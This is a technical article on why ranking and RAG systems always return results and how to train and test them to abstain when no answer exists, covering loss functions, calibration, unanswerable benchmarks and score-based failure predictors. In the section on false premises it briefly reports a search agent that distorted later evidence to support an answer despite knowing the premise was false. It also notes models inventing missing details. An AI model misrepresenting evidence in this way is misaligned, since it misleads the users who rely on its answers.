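# Teaching Retrieval and Ranking Systems to Report That No Relevant Answer Exists

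## Why a ranking system always returns something

Information retrieval systems find the items in a large collection that meet a person's need, and most modern ones do this by ranking. Given a query, the system computes a score for each candidate (a document, a passage, a possible answer), sorts the candidates by score and returns the top few. Web search works this way, and so do the tools that supply chatbots with documents to answer from. The procedure has no step for checking whether any candidate is good enough. A sorted list always has a first entry, so when a query has no good answer, the system still returns the highest-scoring candidates, in the same format as good results.

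The standard definition of the retrieval task already calls for a result. *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval* (Xu, Mo and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as finding a ranked list of the k documents most relevant to the query, and "most relevant" only compares the documents with each other. In the older Boolean model, which the survey also describes, a document counted as relevant only if its terms logically satisfied the query. A Boolean search for "harbour AND overnight AND price" returns nothing when no page contains all three words. Ranking treats relevance as a matter of degree, which helps greatly when people and documents use different words for the same thing, but it also means that the system returns a list even when no document is relevant.

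### One query, followed through the system

Suppose a city puts 10,000 pages about its services into a search tool, and a visitor asks what overnight parking costs in the Harbour Street garage, but no page gives that price.

The retriever first turns the query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compares it with the stored embeddings of all 10,000 pages, and picks the nearest 100. A reranker then processes the query together with each of those 100 pages and scores them again, which is slower but more accurate than comparing embeddings. The system keeps the top k pages, here three: Harbour Street's daytime prices (score 0.84), the overnight prices of a garage on Station Road (0.82) and Harbour Street's opening hours (0.81). In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a language model then writes an answer from these pages.

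Every component has worked as designed, but the language model now has a price for the right garage and a price for the right time of day, and can easily merge them into a confident wrong answer. *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024) lists this first among the failures found in three case studies. When a question is close to the collection's content but has no answer there, the system may answer anyway instead of saying that it does not know. In a small test in *Beyond Top-K* (2026), an embedding-based retrieval system answered four of five questions whose answers were not in the document.

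### Why the scores have no fixed zero

A ranking system could refuse to answer whenever its top score falls below a threshold, say 0.8. Whether this can work depends on what the scores mean, which depends on how the system was trained.

Developers train most embedding retrievers with a contrastive loss, usually the one known as InfoNCE. (A loss is the number that training tries to make small.) Each training example has a query, one relevant passage with score s⁺, and several irrelevant passages with scores s₁, s₂ and so on. Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026), in *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval*, give the usual form:

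L = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ) ) ]

The fraction is a softmax, which turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The loss is small when the relevant passage's share is close to 1. The temperature τ controls how much a given gap in scores affects the shares.

Adding a constant c to every score for the query multiplies each exponential by the same factor, exp(c/τ), which cancels between the numerator and denominator. With τ = 1, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the relevant passage a share of 0.67 and a loss of 0.41. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 give the same share and loss. Training therefore constrains the differences between candidates' scores but not their overall level.

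The constant can also differ between queries, which is why a shared threshold fails. Sheikholeslami, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing What Matters*, prove that adding a separate offset to each query's scores leaves the loss unchanged, and that suitable offsets bring the separation of relevant from irrelevant passages, pooled over all queries, arbitrarily close to chance. In their example, the relevant passage for "Why is the sky blue?" scores 0.85, while the relevant passage for a question about the seasons scores 0.82, lower than the irrelevant passages about the sky. Both lists are perfectly ordered, but no single cut-off separates relevant from irrelevant passages across the two.

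More data would not help, because even the ideal scorer under InfoNCE is determined only up to an additive term, as *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) proves. Other ranking losses share this property because they depend only on differences between scores. *RD-Suite* (2023) shows this for the pairwise loss of RankNet, an early neural ranker. Ranking is easier to learn because the scorer doesn't have to get this term right. In *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, Ma and Collins (2018) showed that the ranking objective recovers the right probabilities even when every input has its own normalising constant, whereas the yes/no version needs a common constant or a scorer flexible enough to absorb the differences.

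### Judging each pair yes or no

The alternative is to take each query–candidate pair by itself and label it relevant (y = 1) or not (y = 0). The loss for one pair is

ℓ = −y log σ(s) − (1 − y) log(1 − σ(s)), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + exp(−s)).

Binary cross-entropy, applied to each candidate separately, depends on the absolute level of the scores. For the scores 2, 1 and 0, with only the first candidate relevant, the three losses add up to 2.1. Subtracting 10 from every score raises the total to 8.0, nearly all of it from the relevant candidate, which the model now gives a 0.0003 probability of being relevant. A score of zero now means a 50% probability of relevance. Rerankers built on language models can use the same loss. In the version described in *Supervised Fine-Tuning or Contrastive Learning?* (2025), the model reads one query-candidate pair at a time, and training raises the probability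 of the correct word, "yes" or "no".

*Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (Bai, Jagerman and colleagues, 2022) derives the target of each loss. The yes/no loss drives σ(s) towards the probability that the candidate is relevant. The softmax loss drives each candidate's share towards that probability divided by the sum of the probabilities over the list. Under the softmax loss, three candidates with probabilities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4 have target shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Three candidates with probabilities of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, as the parking query might have, get the same target shares. If a training query has no relevant candidate, the softmax loss has no relevant score for its numerator, so the query contributes nothing. The yes/no loss still pushes every score down for such a query.

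Bai and colleagues trained the same network with a softmax loss and with a yes/no loss on Web30K, a public dataset of web searches. The two versions ranked almost equally well, with softmax scoring 0.458 and yes/no 0.463 on nDCG@10, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards putting relevant items near the top. But the average gap between predicted probability and actual relevance was 0.55 for softmax and 0.12 for yes/no. Softmax ranked better on two other datasets, which helps explain why people keep using it.

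Many developers now combine a ranking loss with a yes/no loss. Dinzinger, Ghosh Dastidar and Granitzer (2026), in *System One Models Are Not Better Rerankers*, did this so that the output would work as a probability. They trained rerankers on 100,000 queries, each with one relevant passage and 15 hard negatives (irrelevant passages that resemble a relevant one). Sheikholeslami and colleagues instead use a loss that also compares the relevant passage of one query with the irrelevant passages of other queries, so adding a different constant to each query's scores now changes the loss. Adding the same constant to all scores still doesn't, but a single threshold can be adjusted to account for that. For a small encoder on the Natural Questions dataset, the chance that a relevant passage outscores an irrelevant one, pooled over queries, rose from 0.70 to 0.84, while nDCG fell from 0.46 to 0.43.

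A yes/no loss depends on accurate "no" labels, but those are often guesses. Developers usually treat high-ranking unlabeled passages as negatives. Wischounig and colleagues cite an estimate from the RocketQA paper that about 70% of such passages are relevant.

### Bounded scores do not solve it

Many retrievers score by cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1, so a shift can raise a score of 0.85 by at most 0.15. Unrelated texts usually score far from 0, so the fixed range does not restore a natural zero. According to the Hugging Face page for the embedding model *Multilingual-E5-base*, the model's cosine scores lie around 0.7 to 1.0 because it was trained with a temperature of 0.01.

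At a temperature of 0.01, a relevant passage at 0.85 and an irrelevant one at 0.80 differ by 0.05/0.01 = 5 units, so the relevant one gets 99.3% of the softmax probability. The loss is already below 0.01, and pushing the irrelevant passage down to 0 would barely reduce it. In *Cosine Similarity is always HIGH*, a discussion thread about another embedding model, a user asks why sentences that should score 0 get 0.79. The reply is that the scores rank relevant documents above irrelevant ones but "cannot be used as a strong reference for determining relevance".

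### Training queries nearly always have an answer

The loss and the training data together explain why a ranking system always returns something. *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes the normal setting, in which developers have a list of relevant texts for each query and sample the irrelevant ones.

Where a question lacks a relevant text, developers tend to drop it. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, the work that made embedding retrieval standard for question answering, looked for a relevant passage among the top 100 results of a keyword search and discarded the question if none contained the answer. With the trivia dataset TriviaQA this left 60,413 of 78,785 training questions. *Beyond Independent Passages* (2025) follows the same practice, on the ground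 that such questions disrupt training. For teaching order, that is reasonable. The consequence is that the model never meets a list in which everything is wrong, and even a yes/no loss then sees its "no" labels only in lists that also hold a "yes". (The discarded questions would be poor examples of the empty case anyway, because the answer to many of them probably sits somewhere below rank 100.)

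Two lines of work try to add a way to recognize that no candidate is relevant, which training left out. Query performance prediction uses the ranking scores to estimate how well a search went. The other approach adds an explicit "none of these" option, which the system scores against the candidates.

### Four situations behind an unhelpful list

When the top three pages do not answer the parking question, any of four things may have gone wrong, and a useful system would report each one differently.

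The collection may not contain the price. Barnett and colleagues call this missing content, and the correct report is that the collection does not give it. Or there may be a retrieval failure, where the price is in council minutes that the retriever ranked 140th, beyond the 100 pages it passed on. The system could then truthfully report "I did not find it", but not "there is no such information", and a wider search might succeed. Nobody can tell which case it is from the three returned pages alone.

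The system may also retrieve something related but insufficient, such as a page stating that Harbour Street charges its evening rate overnight, without the amount. The best report states what is known and what is missing. Language models handle this case badly, and a partly relevant page can do more harm than a useless one. *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) tested models on which disease a drug treats, offering five diseases and a sixth option for "not enough information". For lovastatin the answer is familial hyperlipidemia, and the page might mention only hyperlipidemia, the broader family. When the page named neither the disease nor its family, the model Qwen2.5-7B chose the sixth option 84% of the time. When the page named the family, the model chose that option only 55% of the time, and 41% of the answers it did give were wrong. The family name itself caused models to abstain less.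 Across the models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, replacing the exact disease with its family on the same page cut abstention by 17 percentage points compared with deleting the sentence.

Finally, the question may rest on a false premise. If the garage closes at ten, there is no overnight price, and the visitor needs to know the closing time. *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request for the opening date of the first Disney Resort in Georgia, which does not exist. Better retrieval does not always help. In one case in *HopRefusalBench* (2026), GPT-5.4, working as a search agent, found enough evidence to show that the premise was false, but then distorted later findings to support an answer.

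Peng and colleagues distinguish six kinds of unanswerable request, including vague requests and requests for a format the system cannot produce, and they judge each reply according to the kind of request. A clarifying question is an acceptable reply to a vague request. If a user asks a text-only system for a photograph, the only acceptable reply is that it cannot supply one. A single relevance score does not show which kind of request the system has received. The three pages could score 0.84, 0.82 and 0.81 in all four parking cases, and a threshold could at most make the system return nothing, without giving a reason.

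### The basic measures

The first four rows below use an example test of 100 queries, of which 80 have an answer in the collection and 20 do not. The system answers 70 queries, including 6 that have no answer in the collection.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of queries for which there is something to find | 80 of 100 = 80% |
| False alarm | The system returns something although nothing relevant exists | 6 of 20 no-answer queries = 30% |
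| Miss | The system returns nothing although a relevant candidate exists | 16 of 80 answerable queries = 20% |
| Coverage | Share of all queries that the system answers | 70 of 100 = 70% |
| AUROC | Chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Answerable queries have top scores of 0.9 and 0.6, no-answer queries 0.7 and 0.4; 3 of 4 pairs are in the right order = 0.75 |
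| Calibration | Agreement between stated probability and observed frequency | Of 10 answers given with 80% confidence, 8 are right |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | Average gap between confidence and accuracy, after sorting answers into groups by confidence and weighting each group by its size | 60 answers at 90% confidence, 80% right; 40 answers at 60%, 55% right; 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08 |

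A stricter system usually makes fewer false alarms but more misses. A system with a poor enough signal makes many of both. The embedding system in *Beyond Top-K* that answered four of the five unanswerable questions also abstained on 11 questions that had an answer.

Any reported AUROC needs checking, because it depends on what counts as a case. Sheikholeslami and colleagues compare relevant with irrelevant passages. Judging whether a system can recognise that a query has no relevant answer requires comparing queries that have an answer with queries that don't, and a high AUROC for passages does not guarantee a high one for queries. ECE also depends on how it is calculated. Bai and colleagues compute it within each query and average the results, while Dinzinger and colleagues pool all pairs, so their figures are not comparable.

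Calibration also holds only for a particular definition of relevance. Dinzinger and colleagues tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for yes/no questions. Its ECE was 0.075 when the question was whether a passage answers the query, but 0.224 when the question was whether the passage is relevant, a looser definition that included directly related information. Its ranking barely changed. Calibration depends just as much on the base rate. The same team rescaled the scores of trained rerankers into probabilities, using queries with about one relevant passage each. When they applied the rescaling to queries with many more relevant passages, the probabilities were far too low. With a cut-off at 50%, the rescaling reduced the F1 of the reranker Prism-4B from 51 to 6 out of 100. F1 combines how many of the kept passages are relevant with how many of the relevant passages are kept.

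## Building test cases that have no answer

Measuring false alarms requires queries that have no answer in the collection. Standard retrieval datasets contain few of these, so developers have to find or construct them. The methods differ in how closely the wrong candidates resemble a right one, and in how certain developers can be that the answer is missing. Methods that produce harder cases also tend to mislabel some of them. Removing a known answer from the collection comes closest to producing hard cases with correct labels.

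### The NIL questions at TREC

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a series of shared evaluations called the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC). In TREC's 2001 question-answering task, systems searched a fixed set of documents for answers to 500 questions and could reply "NIL" if they found none. According to NIST's *Question Source*, a question counted as NIL if the human assessor had found no answer and no competing system had returned a correct one with a supporting document. NIST dropped eight problematic questions, and 49 of the remaining 492 were NIL.

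NIST's *Detecting No Answer* ranks the systems by the share of their NIL replies that were correct. Replying NIL to everything would give 10%, and only five entries got above 25%. The best, LCC1, replied NIL 41 times and was right 31 times. Another entry, insight, caught more of the 49 questions with no answer (38), but it replied NIL 120 times, so it also gave no answer to 82 questions that had one.

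The task kept such questions in later years. NIST's *2003 QA Main Task* lists 30. Voorhees's *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* reports 22 among 230 short factual questions, and scores each system on NIL precision (the share of its NIL replies that were correct) and NIL recall (the share of NIL questions to which it replied NIL). The most accurate system overall had a NIL precision of 0.86 and a NIL recall of 0.55. The runner-up had a precision of only 0.25 and a recall of 0.86. IBM's entry never replied NIL and still tied for fifth place in accuracy, since never abstaining made it miss at most 22 of the 230 questions.

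### From random pairings to near misses

The easiest way to make a no-answer query is to pair a question with an unrelated collection, such as a question about overnight parking at Harbour Street with a library of recipes. The no-answer label is almost certainly right, but such a case only tests whether the system detects a change of subject. The system can also refuse correctly for the wrong reason. Peng and colleagues give the example of asking a Disney chatbot how to commit a financial crime. The chatbot will probably decline because its documents don't cover financial crime, so the refusal is no evidence that it would decline a harmful request closer to its own subject.

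Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, paid crowdworkers to write unanswerable questions that match their paragraphs much more closely. The questions were for SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset in which a system gets one paragraph and must either find the answer there or abstain. Workers wrote up to five of these questions per paragraph. Each question had to refer to things the paragraph mentions, so that a system could not detect it by counting shared words, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. One paragraph lists several American conservation laws and mentions a 1937 treaty on hunting whales without naming it. A careless reader who is asked for the treaty's name could pick the Bald Eagle Protection Act, which is one of the listed laws.

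The workers wrote 53,775 unanswerable questions. The test set has 8,862 questions, of which 4,332 are unanswerable. In 2018, the best of three systems scored 66.3 F1, compared with 89.5 for people. F1 measures the word overlap between the system's answer and the reference answer, and a correct abstention gets full marks. Entries on the dataset's public leaderboard passed the human score in 2019.

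Rajpurkar and colleagues also trained and tested the three systems with unanswerable questions made by a program, which are easier to produce than handwritten ones. The best score was 89.6 when the program swapped names, numbers or antonyms in existing questions, and 83.0 when it paired existing questions with another paragraph from the same article. The best score with the handwritten questions was 67.6, so a developer who tested only on the swaps would have seen a score 22 points higher. The plausible wrong answers accounted for much of the difficulty, as about half of all wrong answers to unanswerable questions matched them exactly.

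### Judging everything the search returns

The SQuAD writers had the paragraph in front of them, but search users usually have not seen the documents. Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues (2023), in *Knowing When You Don't Know*, came closer to ordinary search with NoMIRACL, a dataset in 18 languages. A native speaker read a 100-word snippet from Wikipedia and wrote a question. A combination of three retrievers then fetched up to ten passages from that language's Wikipedia, and annotators judged every one. If none was relevant, the question went into the no-answer set. One such question is what the AC button on a calculator stands for. The search finds the article on calculators, which does not explain the button.

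This method produces hard distractors without anyone writing them, because the retrievers return passages that resemble the question. It also scales well, since 31 annotators were enough to build a dataset with 24,825 queries that have no relevant passage and 31,232 that have at least one.

However, the labels cover only the passages that the annotators judged. If the answer is in the passage at rank 11, the query is a retrieval failure, not a no-answer query. NoMIRACL is therefore a sound test of whether a language model recognises that *these ten passages* do not answer the question, but a poor test of a complete search system, which might be penalised for looking further and finding the answer.

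Thakur and colleagues gave the passages to language models and asked only whether they contained an answer. Llama 2, Orca-2 and Aya-101 wrongly reported one for more than 80% of the no-answer queries, and GPT-4 did so for 35.5%. Mixtral had the lowest false-alarm rate, 17.4%, but it missed the answer in more than 40% of the answerable queries. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Removing the document that holds the answer

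A developer can also start with a question that the system answers correctly and remove the answer from the documents it searches. Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026) did this in *MuninAI* with Munin, an assistant that searches a research group's collection of papers. They used 50 questions from LitQA2, a set of questions about biology papers in which each question depends on a single paper. They asked each question twice, once with the full collection and once without the 49 source papers and the 2,247 text chunks made from them.

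Removal is easy to get wrong. Fischer and colleagues cut off internet access for this test because the assistant could otherwise have found the missing paper online. Before each run, they also checked that all 49 papers were present in the full collection and absent from the copy. They once added a separate index of text chunks to Munin without extending the removal procedure to cover it, which invalidated the test until they noticed.

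The most informative result concerns the questions that Munin answered correctly when it had the paper:

| Language model inside Munin | Correct with the paper | Of these, after removal: abstained | Still correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 32 | 28 | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 | 24 | 2 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 | 16 | 2 | 0 |

The scoring program put two of the gpt-oss-20b cases in no category. Munin abstained in eight or nine cases out of ten, though the counts are small. The overall abstention rate would have been a worse guide, because Munin often abstains even when the paper is there. With Qwen3.8-27B, it did so on 42% of the questions.

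Removing the document that answers a query leaves similar documents in the collection, so the distractors are as hard as the collection allows. The resulting "no answer" label is also more reliable than one based on an annotator's failure to find an answer, although another paper may report the same result.

Fischer and colleagues ran a related test with 100 nonexistent papers, 80 of them specified by an invented DOI (a publication's identifying code). They could leave internet access on because no search can find such a paper. Munin declined 98 times with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and all 100 times with Qwen3.8-27B. With gpt-oss-20b it declined at least 72 times, and in 20 further cases it stopped without replying. Fischer and colleagues rightly did not count these 20 as refusals, because a crash does not show that the system recognised there was no answer.

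### Asking about later events

Events that happen after a collection's cutoff date can be used to write questions it cannot answer. Peng and colleagues automated this in UAEval4RAG, a tool that builds unanswerable requests for any collection. The program extracts key phrases from the collection, looks for recent news about them, and has a language model write a question and an answer from each article. It then searches the collection with the question, and a language model checks that none of the retrieved passages contains the answer. For the city's parking pages, this might produce a question about a fee that the council adopted last week.

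Peng and colleagues generated 600 unanswerable requests for each of four collections based on Wikipedia, covering all six of their categories, and tested them alongside 500 answerable questions. Three of the researchers reviewed samples of 100 requests from two of the collections and found that 92% fitted their intended category.

The questions from the news were among the easiest, probably because recent names and events match little in an older collection. In one test, a system using GPT-4o gave an acceptable reply to 81% of them, and one using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 95%. The figures for vague requests were 17% and 30%. News questions also go out of date, because a model trained on the articles may be able to answer them.

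### AbstentionBench and more recent scores

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) built *AbstentionBench* to test whether language models abstain across many kinds of question. They reviewed 82 datasets, kept 17 (including SQuAD 2.0) and made three more from mathematics and science problems by deleting the text before the final question. The benchmark has over 35,000 questions, including some with false premises, some that nobody can answer and some that lack necessary details. It tests language models without a retriever.

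The 20 models abstained almost every time they should have on one set of questions with unknown answers, but almost never on MediQ, a medical set with missing details. Increasing the size of Llama models from 8 to 405 billion parameters made hardly any difference. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average in the two pairs of models that Kirichenko and colleagues compared. The models often invented the missing details and then solved the completed problem. An automatic judge decided whether each reply was an abstention, and it was right in 88% of the cases that people checked, so small differences between models mean little.

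The models in AbstentionBench are now old. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including the newer Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, on more than 3,500 questions without any documents. A model could answer, report that the question was flawed, or report that it was beyond the model's ability. On mathematics, Gemini 3 Flash solved 90% of the solvable problems and GPT-4o solved 38%. But Gemini 3 Flash was worse at recognising flawed problems, with an F1 of 58 against GPT-4o's 82.

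The apparent decline is hard to interpret because the two models were not scored on quite the same problems. The F1 compares flawed problems with the solvable problems that each model got wrong. For Gemini 3 Flash, those are the hardest tenth of a set of olympiad problems, which are easier to mistake for flawed ones. The figures do support the conclusion that greater skill at solving problems has not by itself made abstention reliable. Munin's results are better, but it has an explicit procedure for reporting that a paper does not contain the answer.

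### What spoils a test set

**The wording of a question can reveal that it has no answer.** People writing unanswerable questions may use words like "never", and a model can then learn to abstain when it sees the word, without reading the passage. In a sample of 100 unanswerable SQuAD 2.0 questions, Rajpurkar and colleagues found that 9% relied on an added or removed negation. You can check for this by training a simple classifier to predict from the question alone whether it has an answer. Its AUROC should be close to 0.5.

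If it is much higher, the answerable questions need to be more like the unanswerable ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023), 1,032 unanswerable questions came from websites such as Quora, and 2,337 answerable questions were chosen from three existing datasets because they were closest in meaning to the unanswerable ones. The shortened problems in AbstentionBench have the same final question as the originals, but their length could still reveal that they are unanswerable. Document removal avoids this problem because the question is word for word the same in both conditions.

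A question may be labeled unanswerable only because nobody judged the document that answers it. According to NIST's *Main Task* (2002), systems at TREC found correct answers to some questions for which the assessors had found none. NIST could correct a label only if a 2001 system had found the answer, so a better system that answered one of the 49 NIL (no-answer) questions correctly today would be marked wrong. Test sets built from real users' questions have the same problem. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) reports on 800 supposedly unanswerable questions in six languages, some of which lacked an answer only because the dataset's makers had not retrieved the right article.

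Recent tests still carry this risk. Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible Benchmark and Evidence-Retrieval Software Framework for Silicon Detector R&D Literature*, report that their best retrieval system led to a correct refusal on all 12 of their no-answer queries, but they had not checked those queries against all 8,442 text chunks in the collection. The sample is also very small. A system that wrongly answers one such query in five would still refuse all 12 about 7% of the time.

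Developers can check that an answer is really missing by searching for it with several different retrievers, including a keyword search, and reading further down the results than the tested system does. They should also read the answers their strongest systems give to questions labeled unanswerable, since some will be correct. Checking a random sample by hand gives an estimate of how many labels are still wrong. In the SQuAD 2.0 sample, 7% of the questions labeled unanswerable had an answer.

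**Answers learned in training.** Removing a paper from the collection does not remove anything the model learned from it in training. Without any documents, the three models in the Munin study answered 34% to 41% of 199 LitQA2 questions correctly. Some of those answers may be lucky guesses, but others probably come from training. Test builders can ask every question without documents first, then drop the ones the model gets right or report them separately.

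Another safeguard is to require evidence. TREC systems had to name a document with each answer, and assessors did not accept a right answer if the document did not support it. A general chatbot may reasonably answer from memory, but an assistant advertised as answering only from the city's own pages should not.

A test case with no answer can be too easy if its distractors are obviously irrelevant. On NoMIRACL, models raised the fewest false alarms in Swahili and Yoruba. Thakur and colleagues suspect that these languages' small Wikipedias contain few passages close to the question, so the irrelevant ones are easy to spot. GPT-3.5 had a false-alarm rate of 25% in Swahili and 95% in Bengali, and easier passages in Swahili may explain part of that gap.

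One check is to count the words each query shares with its top candidate and see how well that count alone separates answerable from no-answer queries. If it separates them well, the test doesn't require any understanding. Another is to see whether each no-answer query has a candidate that offers the right type of answer, such as a price when the question asks for one. Rajpurkar and colleagues cite an older dataset in which 65% of the no-answer passages had no plausible answer.

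### Why the test needs answerable queries too

A system that always abstains is perfect on the no-answer half of a test, and useless. Even sensible changes can mislead anyone who looks at one half alone. When Thakur and colleagues repeated the instructions at the end of the prompt, Mistral-7B's misses fell from 25.5% to 10.3%, which looks like a clear improvement until one sees that false alarms rose from 40.0% to 55.9%. Peng and colleagues observed the reverse. On a set of questions that require several facts, their strictest prompt raised acceptable replies to unanswerable requests from 62% to 88%, but correct answers to the other questions fell from 49% to 16%. A milder prompt achieved 86% and 44%. (An audit for hidden behaviour in AI models needs the same balance, with clean controls beside the models that have something to find.)

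Suppose three systems take a test with 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable queries. The first system always abstains. The second always answers, and is right on 80% of the answerable queries. The third adds an imperfect abstention step to the second.

| | Always abstains | Never abstains | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable, right answer | 0 | 560 | 530 |
| Answerable, wrong answer | 0 | 140 | 70 |
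| Answerable, abstains (miss) | 700 | 0 | 100 |
| Unanswerable, abstains | 300 | 0 | 240 |
| Unanswerable, answers (false alarm) | 0 | 300 | 60 |
| Right decisions out of 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 560 (56%) | 770 (77%) |
| Coverage | 0% | 100% | 66% |
| Share of its answers that are right | none given | 56% | 80% |

The system that always abstains scores highest on the 300 unanswerable queries, with 100% against 80% for the realistic system. The system that never abstains scores highest on the 700 answerable queries, with 80% against 76% for the realistic system. The realistic system scores highest only when the test includes both kinds of query. Its abstention step lost 30 right answers but prevented 70 wrong answers and 240 false alarms.

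Peng and colleagues use a joint score that weights correct answers at 0.7 and acceptable replies to unanswerable requests at 0.3. On this test, the joint score equals the share of right decisions because the weights match the proportions of answerable and unanswerable requests. They advise users to choose their own weights.

Label errors can also inflate the false alarm count. If 7% of the 300 queries labeled unanswerable do have an answer, as in the SQuAD 2.0 sample, then 21 labels are wrong, and up to that many of the realistic system's 60 false alarms could be correct answers.

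The mix of queries also affects which system looks best. If only 50 of 1,000 queries were unanswerable and each system behaved as before, the system that never abstains would make 760 right decisions and the realistic one about 759, even though the first would give 240 wrong answers and the second about 105. Developers should therefore report results for answerable and unanswerable queries separately, so that others can work out what to expect from their own mix.

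## Judging from the scores whether a search has failed

To abstain on the right queries, a system needs some sign that a search has gone badly. The retrieval scores take the least extra computation to check, because the retriever has already produced them. Query performance prediction (QPP) estimates how good a search result is without anyone judging the documents. It began with keyword search engines, long before embedding retrievers were common. Its methods need very little computation and usually beat chance at identifying failed searches, though often not by much. The studies described here tested them almost entirely on queries that do have an answer.

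### Four formulas from keyword search

Cronen-Townsend, Zhou and Croft introduced the clarity score in *Predicting Query Performance* (2002). It compares the words in the top documents with the words in the whole collection. If the search has settled on one topic, a few words will be far more common in the results than elsewhere. If the results are a jumble of topics, their vocabulary will look like that of the collection. The formula is

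clarity(q) = Σ_w P(w|q) · log₂ [ P(w|q) / P(w|C) ]

P(w|C) is the share of word w in the collection C, and P(w|q) is its share in the top documents, with better-matching documents counting for more. If "parking" makes up 10% of the words in the top pages and 1% of the words on all the city's pages, it adds 0.10 × log₂ 10 = 0.33 to the clarity score. A word like "the", which is equally common in both, adds nothing.

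Clarity measures whether the results share a topic, so it would not detect the failure in the Harbour Street example, where all three pages use words about parking.

The next three formulas use scores instead of words. Let s₁ to s_k be the top k scores in descending order, μ their mean, and s_C the score the system would give the whole collection if it were one long document. Zhou and Croft proposed weighted information gain (WIG) in 2007:

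WIG(q) = (1/k) · Σᵢ (sᵢ − s_C) / √n

where n is the number of words in the query. A good search should find documents that match the query much better than the collection as a whole does. The square root compensates for the wider range of scores that long queries produce. Subtracting s_C also gives each query its own reference point, so a constant added to all of a query's scores cancels out.

Shtok, Kurland and colleagues (2012) looked at the spread of the scores instead. Their measure, normalized query commitment (NQC), is the standard deviation of the top scores divided by the size of the collection's score:

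NQC(q) = √[ (1/k) · Σᵢ (sᵢ − μ)² ] / |s_C|

Some methods treat the mean score as roughly that of a document that resembles the query but doesn't answer it. If some documents score well above the mean, the search has probably found something relevant.

Spread alone ignores how high the scores are, and Tao and Wu (2014) combined the two in score magnitude and variance (SMV):

SMV(q) = (1/k) · Σᵢ sᵢ · |ln(sᵢ/μ)| / s_C

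Each document contributes its score multiplied by that score's logarithmic distance from the mean, so a spread among high scores counts for more than the same spread among low ones. An embedding retriever does not normally score the whole collection as one document, so newer studies often replace that score, s_C, with a value computed from the retrieved list.

### Two lists with the same top score

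Suppose two queries each return five documents. The top document scores 0.85 in both searches, but the other four scores are very different. A threshold on the top score would treat the two searches alike.

| | Flat list | Steep list |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.85, 0.84, 0.84, 0.83, 0.83 | 0.85, 0.62, 0.60, 0.59, 0.58 |
| Score gap (first minus fifth) | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Mean | 0.838 | 0.648 |
| Standard deviation | 0.0075 | 0.102 |
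| Standard deviation × top score | 0.0064 | 0.087 |

For the flat list, the squared distances from the mean add up to 0.00028. Dividing by 5 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.0075. The steep list's is nearly 14 times as large. One document in the steep list scores well above the others, which suggests that the retriever has found what the query asks for. The five documents in the flat list match about equally well, which often happens when all of them are on the right topic but none answers the query.

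The gap and the standard deviation also avoid the problem of scores without a fixed zero, because adding a constant to every score for a query changes neither of them. Adding a constant does change the product in the last row, because the product includes the top score.

WIG ranks the two lists in the opposite order. If the collection's score is 0.50 and both queries have four words, WIG is 0.169 for the flat list and 0.074 for the steep one, because it increases with the average score. Which order is right depends on what the documents contain.

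### When a flat list is a good one

Suppose the visitor asks where to park near the harbour, and the city has a page for each of five garages there. All five pages answer the question, and their scores could easily match those in the flat list. A system that abstains when the gap is small would refuse to answer, even though it had found five good answers.

A steep drop in scores after the first result can mislead too. If only one page mentions Harbour Street, it will score well above the others whether or not it gives the overnight price.

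Bai and colleagues' derivation implies that an ideal ranker trained with a softmax loss can give a list of likely answers the same score differences as a list of almost certain failures. A predictor that uses only score differences cannot distinguish these lists. Real rankers do not match this ideal exactly, so such predictors may still work in practice.

### The Magnitude Mirage

Many RAG systems discard documents whose score falls below a fixed value, and the widely used toolkits LangChain and LlamaIndex support this. *The Magnitude Mirage* (Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026), the broadest recent test, compares the top score with five predictors based on spread, using 28 datasets from three benchmarks. In the four BEIR datasets, relevant documents mostly resemble the query in meaning. The 12 TEMPO datasets add conditions about time, which a document on the right subject can fail to meet.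 The 12 BRIGHT datasets require reasoning, such as finding the theorem that solves a given problem.

The main comparison covers 11 retrievers: the keyword method BM25, seven embedding models, and three models trained for searches that need reasoning. A search counted as successful if at least one relevant document was among the top 25. The table gives each predictor's AUROC for telling successful searches from failed ones, averaged over the retrievers.

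| Predictor | BEIR (meaning) | TEMPO (time) | BRIGHT (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top score, s₁ | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Score gap, s₁ − s₂₅ | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Standard deviation of the 25 scores | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
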